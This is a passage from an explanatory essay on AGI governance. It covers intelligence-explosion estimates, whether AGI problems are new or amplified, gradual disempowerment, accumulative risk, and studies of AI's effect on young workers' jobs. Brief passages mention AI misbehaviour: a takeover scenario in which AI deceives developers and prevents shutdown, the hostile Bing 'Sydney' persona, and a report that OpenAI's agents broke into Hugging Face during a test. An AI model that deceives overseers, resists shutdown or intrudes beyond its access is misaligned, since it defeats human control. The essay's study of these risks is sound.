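General AI could also do research on AI itself. Regulators usually learn from accidents. After a product injures people, investigators find out why and the legislature changes the rules, which can take years. If AI systems designed their own successors, a rule might be out of date before it came into force. How serious this is depends on how much AI could speed up research, which MacAskill and Moorhouse try to estimate.

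### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse define AGI by DeepMind's Expert level. Their calculation, however, starts from the point at which AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together. They call AI's contribution "AI research effort" and measure it by the number of people who could do the same work. In early 2025 they estimated its growth from these trends:

- Developers used about 4.5 times as much computing power each year for their largest training runs.
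- Better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality to about a third each year. With the growth in computing power, this made training more than ten times as effective every year.
- Developers can use that improvement to make models cheaper to run, so the same hardware supports about ten times as many copies. Prices fit this estimate. A million tokens, or fragments of text, cost $20 with GPT-3.5 in late 2022, while a better model cost about $0.04 less than three years later.
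- The computing power available to run models grew about 2.5-fold a year.

AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year (10 times 2.5) if all the progress went into running more copies. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse divide a rise of 2,400% by one of 4% and say that AI effort is growing 600 times faster. Comparing doubling times gives a lower ratio of about 80, because AI effort would double in under three months and human effort in almost 18 years. On either measure, AI would do most of the world's research soon after its effort matched that of humans.

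More research does not bring a proportional increase in progress. To allow for this, they use an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. Dividing by A^2.4 accounts for discoveries getting harder, since researchers make the easy ones first. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year to make up for the harder discoveries. After ten years, it would be about 620 times its original level (21.5 × 1.4^10).

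They give two scenarios for the decade after AI research effort matches human research effort. In the conservative one, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, but AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress at the past rate. In the aggressive scenario, AI research effort rises 25-fold a year because AI also speeds up research on AI.

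They put the odds of such a self-sustaining loop at about even. Most inventions that help inventors do not start one. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 must have saved Xerox's own engineers some time, but not enough for them to build better photocopiers faster and faster. A loop in AI software would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance.

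One of the paper's figures is inconsistent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect experiments and equipment to slow research, so they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. They then compare this with a conservative case of "ten billion-fold", but their table gives ten-million-fold. The smaller number still exceeds the requirement, but by a factor of a thousand instead of a million.

To show what such a decade would mean for governments, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. Scientists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

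As technology sped up, people would not think any faster and many official timetables would stay the same, so history would not simply run faster. For example, the FDA must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. That may be why a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

### Which of the grand challenges are new

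MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this decade to bring a series of "grand challenges", meaning developments whose handling would significantly affect how well the future goes.

| Challenge | Example | New or amplified |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems deceive their developers and prevent a shutdown | New, if they can defeat every outside check |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized drones | Mostly amplified |
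| Concentrated power | A few people own most wealth, or a ruler commands AI soldiers | Wealth: amplified. Soldiers who never refuse: new |
| Locked-in values | A regime keeps replacing its AI staff with copies of one loyal model | Partly new, since human loyalty fades |
| Digital minds | AI systems that may have feelings and can multiply | New |
| Space | One country seizes the solar system's resources first | Amplified |
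| Competitive pressure | Countries that cut corners on safety get ahead | Amplified |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI argues persuasively for false claims | Mostly amplified |
| Abundance | Great new wealth reaches only a few people | Amplified |
| Unknown developments | Discoveries that nobody has imagined | Impossible to say |

Digital minds are the clearest case of a new problem. Animal welfare law already protects creatures whose experience people understand poorly, but digital minds, unlike animals, could quickly make many copies of themselves. If every digital mind had a vote, those that copied themselves fastest would win elections. Courts would also have to decide whether deleting a system counts as death when a saved copy could replace it. Commercial pressure would make it harder to tell which systems have feelings, since companies can profit both from AI companions that seem to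 have them and from AI workers trained to deny having any. These problems matter only if AI systems can have interests, and nobody knows how to test for that.

If AI speeds up AI research, the cause is also new, because no earlier technology could take over the work of improving itself. The effect on regulation is more familiar. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that governments already face a "pacing problem", in which digital technology changes faster than law, and say that an intelligence explosion would make it ten times worse. Whether existing remedies would still work depends on why an institution is slow. Congress could shorten a delay set by law, such as the FDA's notice period, but it could not build trust between two hostile governments within a week.

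Arms races and concentrated wealth are existing problems that general AI would amplify, and the people who warn about them largely agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that many of the challenges they discuss are not "about" AI, which "accelerates and reorders the pace at which these challenges arrive". Aguirre's list of dangers includes job losses, mass surveillance and propaganda, and he says in the Keep The Future Human chapter that existing AI is already causing many of them. He says social media did similar damage and "AI would just hugely amp up many of the same dynamics". He also allows that AI at the level of human experts might be manageable, since societies already more or less manage large numbers of clever, independent people. His prediction that humans will lose control therefore depends mainly on the next step, from human level to superintelligence.

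A well-aligned superintelligence might solve many of these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some can wait for it, but think others would arrive before it could help. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control whatever AI came later. Rivals also have more reason to promise to share power before they know who will win. To avoid starting too late, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark the beginning of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

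### Prevention, adaptation or private regulators

Aguirre would rather prevent the explosion. He sees four ways for the race between companies and countries to end: the competitors stop, one of them wins and stops the rest, they destroy one another's ability to compete, or several build superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks a competitor close to winning would invite attack, and that if several succeeded, they would lose control of their systems or threaten one another with them. This is mostly a familiar argument about arms races, except that the weapon might also defeat its owner. His example of a way out of such a race comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war.

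He wants governments to cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would also face strict liability, which makes them pay for harm even if they were not careless. Other AI could continue as a tool, and he thinks governments can manage its risks.

Doker doubts that any fixed set of rules would be enough to govern AGI. She applies Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's 1973 theory of social planning problems. They called a problem "tame" if experts can check whether a solution is right, and "wicked" if people disagree about what the problem is, nobody can say when it has been solved, and every attempt to solve it permanently changes the situation. Doker finds all ten of their traits of wicked problems in AGI. For instance, experts dispute its definition, and its development has no natural end because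 a system might set its own purposes. She criticises the AI Act for treating AI as a product with an intended purpose, which AGI would not have. She argues that regulators should instead keep revising their rules, and should start before AGI arrives.

The theory is a good reason not to expect one statute to settle the matter, but it is weak evidence that AGI is unprecedented. One of the ten traits is that every wicked problem is essentially unique, so uniqueness cannot set AGI apart from poverty or climate change. Doker cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant's view that all new technologies pose wicked problems. She also attributes biased AI decisions to human prejudices that AI amplifies. Autonomy remains distinctive in her account, and it raises the question of whether a stop button would work.

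Ball makes a narrower claim about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. He thinks that if their abilities are as novel as many in the industry expect, they will need "qualitatively different" governance from the major technologies of the past 50 years. He gives four reasons. Developers want these systems to do any mental task that a person can do at a computer, and some of those tasks are crimes. Software can be copied without limit. An expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so many more people can use it. Researchers do not fully understand how the systems work or how to control them.

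Yet Ball thinks a general-purpose regime for AI is probably impossible at present, because AI's uses are too varied and the state cannot easily see what small developers are doing. He would focus on the few companies at the frontier. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers who chose to take part. Certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

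Ball expects existing law to work reasonably well for self-driving cars and robots, and he wants prosecution to remain the main response to crimes committed with AI. The 10,000 frauds in his example are therefore an amplified problem, as long as the law can also make developers take precautions. Manufacturers of other dangerous products already have such duties. His proposal is new mostly in who checks that developers meet them.

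### Bottlenecks, guesswork and forecasts

Physical experiments, such as the drug trials that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, are an obstacle to a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress could be fast even if medicine made no progress. AI could also simulate some experiments and plan the others far better, and companies would have strong reasons to invest in laboratories and robots.

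Recent progress in mathematics supports the point about averages. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November when AI systems helped prove the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis and a 16-year-old used AI on her laptop to solve combinatorial conjectures. People still set the agenda and had to make sense of the results. Mathematics needs no laboratory, however, and a century of progress in it would give governments less to deal with than a century of progress in weapons. The average could therefore rise as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect while many of their grand challenges arrive slowly.

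A footnote in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper strengthens the objection. If researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel and have to wait for one experiment before planning the next, each additional AI researcher would contribute less than the last. In one model of this, a ten-million-fold rise in research effort makes technology advance only about 13 times faster, even if discoveries never get harder. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" on those assumptions.

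Institutions are another bottleneck, but their slowness can help or hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption by firms and agencies to give governments time, while MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that governments themselves will be too slow. A developer can use AI for its own research without waiting for customers to reorganise their offices, so slow adoption would do little to delay an intelligence explosion inside the company. It would still delay many of the effects outside.

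The inputs to the estimate are also uncertain. For the growth of training compute from 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that research effort grows in line with the number of AI researchers, and they acknowledge room for disagreement. They answer that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far faster than it does now. That is true, but it would not grow fast enough to produce a century of progress in a decade. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which compounds to less than a ninefold increase over a decade, compared with the 600-fold increase their model requires. Their conclusion would still hold under a smaller slowdown, since doubling every year would be enough.

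The accuracy of past forecasts gives a reason to take such extrapolations seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the least accurate. AI company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and they overestimated only slightly. However, these results concern progress in AI, and an intelligence explosion also depends on how much that progress speeds up the rest of science.

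Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ by decades. Two of them come from co-founders of DeepMind, which is trying to build it. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median forecast of 2050 for AGI from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters surveyed that spring. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. Such forecasts show what people expect but cannot settle whether the resulting problems would be new. MacAskill and Moorhouse's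 advice does not depend on a precise date. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, and that much of the preparation would waste little if it never came.

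## The view that gradual growth turns old problems into new ones

Some writers think AI will take over work in small steps, each much like earlier automation, until the usual ways of correcting mistakes stop working. They expect no single invention to separate the old problems from the new. Under the definitions used here, a problem that develops this way starts as an amplified one and becomes new when the existing remedy stops working. The imaginary benefit office would reach that point if it stopped training caseworkers and, years later, nobody outside the system could judge an appeal.

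### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative whether or not anyone demands it. This dependence may matter more than the steering, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

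In the economy, a café serves the coffee its customers like because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, wages would stop reaching most households, and firms would earn more by serving whoever had money instead. Few firms could avoid handing work to AI, because a company that required human approval for every decision might lose to a faster rival. The change could begin before AI could do the work, since students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over.

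Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, but AI systems that write and recommend could keep such a belief in circulation even if it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. However, people did most of the spreading, so the example is weak evidence that culture could stop depending on them.

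Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and would have less reason to listen to them if AI filled those roles.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another, for example by voting for a tax on AI profits that pays everyone an income, only shifts the burden. Households would no longer be poor, but they would depend on a state that no longer relied on taxing their earnings. A later government could cut the payments with little harm to itself. The companies that paid the tax could lobby for the cut and buy media outlets to promote it. Citizens could still vote against it, but they could no longer threaten to strike.

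None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone, so solving misalignment in each system would not be enough to prevent it. People might stay rich and lose only their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, competition from AI makes land, energy and other necessities too expensive for them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside government. Selective public outrage makes human debate look inefficient, so officials hand more decisions to AI. They gradually lose the ability to challenge those decisions, until they have formal authority they cannot use.

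Parts of this have happened before. States that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens as taxpayers, but even they need people to staff the police and the army. It would be new for a society to lose all these kinds of dependence at once. This would also differ from ordinary neglect. An underfunded regulator can do its job once a government decides to fund it, but in this scenario nobody with the power to fund it would have much reason to.

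### Sudden and accumulated catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible decline. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system told to make paperclips turns the world's resources into paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more causes it to collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

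Her scenario is set in 2040 and combines manipulation, poor security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. One chain of events in it begins with household devices:

1. Criminals break into internet-connected fridges and mirrors to steal people's identities.
2. Attackers link the hijacked devices into AI-powered networks that can overload the computers of power and communications companies.
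3. A coordinated attack on power grids causes blackouts across three continents.
4. Financial markets, which AI has already made unstable, crash, and people riot.
5. Years of fake videos and propaganda have destroyed public trust, so governments struggle to restore order.
6. With every government busy at home, nobody coordinates a global response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Each step has a familiar remedy, such as security standards for devices, backup power or a halt to trading, but each depends on the rest of society working. Engineers can repair a damaged grid in peacetime, but they may be unable to reach it during a war. The accumulated damage would therefore be a new problem, even though its parts are familiar. Kasirzadeh attributes this damage to many separate systems, so it could happen without general AI. If she is right, a government that waited for AGI before acting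 could miss the danger.

Kasirzadeh's example is less gradual than her theory. She writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, but the attack in her example, on the grids of three continents, would be a disaster in almost any society. She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing the worldwide disruption caused by COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it is much weaker evidence that societies could not recover, because most of them did.

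Kasirzadeh recommends central, international oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to that for nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. Financial regulators already do something like this when they look for risks that no single bank can see.

### The quarrel over near-term and long-term risks

Accumulative risk spans an older division between researchers who study present harms and those who study possible catastrophes. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) recount in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted to bridge this division, described "two seemingly separate communities". One community worked on biased algorithms, privacy and self-driving car accidents, and some of its members called talk of superintelligence a distraction. Some in the other thought the risks from superintelligence mattered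 far more than everything else.

Prunkl and Whittlestone objected that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. For example, today's systems might change people's expectations of privacy for generations, a distant effect of present technology. Researchers who used only the two labels could overlook such cases or misread one another. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument did not assume that it was coming soon.

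A year later, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested in *Bridging the Gap* that the two communities could work together without settling their differences. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. They recommend such an agreement when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

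History gives some support to their advice. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think the researchers missed a chance to shape policy. But this kind of agreement works only for measures that both theories support, so it cannot settle the dispute over open models, where the two sides want opposite policies.

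### What two opposed camps agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement from both sides, lists 11 points on which they agree. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The most important point of agreement is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, but that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Strong AGI here means systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and that do virtually everything faster and more cheaply.

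Some of their expectations can already be compared with events.

| Shared expectation in November 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course: the best models had outgrown METR's test by May |
| Before strong AGI, AI cannot work alone for long periods | Overtaken in software, where models can finish about a week's worth of human work |
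| AI will probably not discover new science independently by early 2029 | In doubt: AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, as VentureBeat reported, though people set the agenda |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Open: Narayanan's group found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy |
| Alignment remains unsolved | Borne out: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test |

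The progress on benchmarks also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that a high score does not mean AI can do the job. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

Models' growing ability to work alone for long periods matters more for the gradual view. Both camps had treated this ability as a mark of strong AGI, yet models gained it in software work while still doing worse on tasks that call for judgment. If the abilities that make up strong AGI arrive separately, nobody will be able to name the day AI stopped being normal. The *AI 2027* team allows for this in a footnote, saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

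The camps still disagree about speed. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long experience in the real world. They say their framework might remain useful if strong AGI came slowly, but that the end of that path is too far off to plan for. Kulveit and colleagues worry about that slow path, so the agreement offers little reassurance about it.

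It might even have opposite effects. Both camps oppose giving today's AI control over government decisions or technology companies, and withholding that control would slow the loss of human influence there. But they also say that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that spread to make workers unnecessary.

### A threshold that nobody has set

A claim that problems become new at some point is hard to test unless someone specifies that point. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. But they leave the level at which human influence becomes "critically compromised" to future research. Kasirzadeh also leaves her thresholds for later work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human influence from 0 to 1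 but doesn't calibrate it or set a universal threshold.

Without a threshold for disempowerment, the theory can fit almost any outcome. Poverty would count as absolute disempowerment, but if people became rich, their wealth might hide a loss of influence. Finding that people have little influence would not be enough to confirm the theory, because majorities in today's democracies already often fail to get what they want.

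However, the mechanism makes predictions that could fail. Suppose AI took over a large share of paid work, and for years afterwards governments still changed course when voters objected and companies still obeyed court orders against their interests. That would be strong evidence that institutions can serve people without needing their labour.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes losing influence from permanently losing any realistic way to regain it. Nobody can observe permanence in advance, but an organisation can test whether it could still take back a particular task. The benefit office could switch off its AI for a month each year and see whether staff still decided claims correctly and on time. If they did worse every year, the office would know it was approaching a threshold and could resume training caseworkers before reaching it.

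### Whether elections and competition could correct the drift

One objection is that people would notice and resist. Voters could remove a government that let them grow poor, and customers could leave a company that served them badly. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people's capacity to organise. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may organise more effectively than the Luddites did. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so a loss of human influence in one need not become global.

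This is a good reason to doubt that the change would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect that people would reverse it. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI but accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect.

Tom Davidson, who studies the risk that AI will concentrate power, doubts that everyone would lose out. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people would still own companies and machines after wages disappeared, and that governments could tax anything AI systems earned. People who used AI in ways that harmed them would visibly do worse, so others would copy those who flourished. He thinks it much more likely that a handful of rich owners and officials would hold the power. If developers solve alignment, he guesses that all humans losing power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from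 misaligned AI. On his account, the danger is closer to an amplified oligarchy, although these oligarchs would not need anyone's labour.

Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, so more would depend on the state just as its need for citizens declined. He also doubts that people who kept formal power would keep real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. A commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion, execution and the threat of more, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. Another participant, answering for Kulveit, argued that a society without wages would be more fragile because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

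Competition is unlikely to solve the problem, because in this account it drives the change, and customers can put pressure on a company only while they have money to spend. Elections are more promising, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that does not, so voters would need governments to cooperate across borders.

Davidson sees the slow pace as a reason to wait, since people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have better AI to help them. Waiting is sensible if they will be as able to act later as they are now, but Kulveit disputes that. Davidson also suggests that governments could give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that their income did not depend on a new political decision every year. The state would still have to protect those investments. The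 scheme would work best if set up early, since a legislature has most reason to create it while it still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

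## What AI has done to jobs so far

Employers still need people for most of the work they pay for. In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4%, which is low by historical standards. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that the rate fell because people left the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Economists cannot isolate the effect of AI from national totals like these, because interest rates and population change affect them too. Instead, they compare workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it cannot. Most of their results concern chatbots and provide little evidence about the agents of 2026.

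### Robots and the task model

Much of this research relies on a model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in the 2010s. They treat a job as a set of tasks and ask which of them machines take over. Automation displaces workers from those tasks, which lowers the demand for labour. It also makes production cheaper, so firms may sell more and hire people for the tasks that remain. Firms may also create new tasks that people do better than machines. In the benefit office, for example, a scoring formula would save caseworkers from adding up points, but somebody would have to check the formula and answer claimants who disputed their scores. Because these effects push employment in opposite directions, the total could rise or fall.

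In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly offset the displacement of workers by automation in the United States in the four decades after the Second World War. After 1987, displacement sped up and new tasks appeared more slowly. Their *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. One more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the share of adults in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing employment but that job growth in services offset the loss.

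These studies cover narrow automation in an earlier period. A welding robot can only weld, so a displaced welder could look for work that robots could not do. General-purpose models affect a different and wider set of tasks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) notes that earlier automation mostly replaced routine manual and rule-based work, whereas generative AI can do much of the writing and analysis in office jobs.

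One study sampled 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and used a language model to judge which of the listed tasks AI could speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, employers asked for fewer such tasks. About 52% of the decline came from advertising different jobs, 39% from changing the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest from the two together. A count of jobs by occupation would not show the changes within jobs.

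### A 19% gap for young workers

The best-known evidence that general-purpose AI may have reduced employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The economists ranked occupations and divided them into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks.

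They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, they would have had 110 young workers in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, a shortfall of 19%. The shortfall was 15% in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

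The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer newcomers. Young people already in jobs exposed to AI did not leave or lose them more often than before. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes a monthly update, reports that employment fell sharply among young software developers and customer service representatives but grew among young home health aides.

This resembles the displacement in the task model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude use to separate occupations in which users mostly hand over whole tasks from those in which they work through tasks with the model. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but showed no consistent fall in the second. One possible reason is that language models have learned what textbooks and manuals teach, which is most of what a new graduate can offer, while experienced staff also know things that nobody has written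 down. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so something else affecting graduates could explain part of it. In their main statistical comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. If graduates were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI hurts graduates because it does the work they trained for, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

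Another difficulty is that the trend began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did better than others early in the pandemic, then started to lose that lead in mid-2020. Since then, young workers in exposed occupations have lost about 30 points relative to those in the least exposed ones. About 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took these workers below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

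The gap is also much smaller in a nationwide Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP payroll records. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. The payroll result is therefore more convincing for office work in business than for the economy as a whole.

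Finally, the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method after the economists improved their data processing, though they still point in the same direction. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revised study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they do not regard any single study as definitive, including their own.

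### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that conditions in jobs exposed to AI began to worsen too early for ChatGPT to have been the cause. They used unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. Office workers in exposed occupations normally face a much lower risk than, for example, construction workers. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and the risk in exposed occupations levelled off after the release.

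The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more. They also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were getting fewer of the most exposed jobs before the launch. These classes also got fewer well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that graduate hiring had weakened broadly. But the extra pay associated with an exposed first job shrank by about 70% after the launch, which fits the AI explanation better.

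Insurance claims are poorly suited to testing the payroll result, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim. The LinkedIn records of new jobs end in December 2024, so they miss the later widening of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference to their result, and that the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

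Government employment records suggest that employment among young people has fallen for more than one reason. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, sorts combinations of industry and state by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the decline. Hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. If AI caused that early drop, employers must have been acting mostly on what they expected it to do.

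Unemployment figures show less sign of an AI effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment rose over three years for young people without degrees as well as for graduates, although far fewer of those without degrees work in exposed occupations. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. This does not contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop instead is not unemployed, though she may have lost the career she trained for.

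### Firms that adopted chatbots

Comparisons between occupations cannot show whether the firms that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They compared changes over time among workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes among those that had not. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

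Young people's share of employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 8%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the fall. On the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data, they accounted for only 0.14 points of it.

The work itself did change. In workplaces that promoted or supplied chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the output or writing rules for its use. Among all users, 85% spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. The task model would predict this if new work were offsetting displacement. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will adapt slowly.

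The findings for France are similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from total employment at other firms.

These results are evidence against the idea that a firm stops hiring juniors once it adopts a chatbot. They are weaker evidence against effects that reach every firm at once. If employers in general hired less because they expected AI to improve, adopters and non-adopters would look alike. The Danish records also end before the AI agents of 2026 were available.

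### What a null result can rule out

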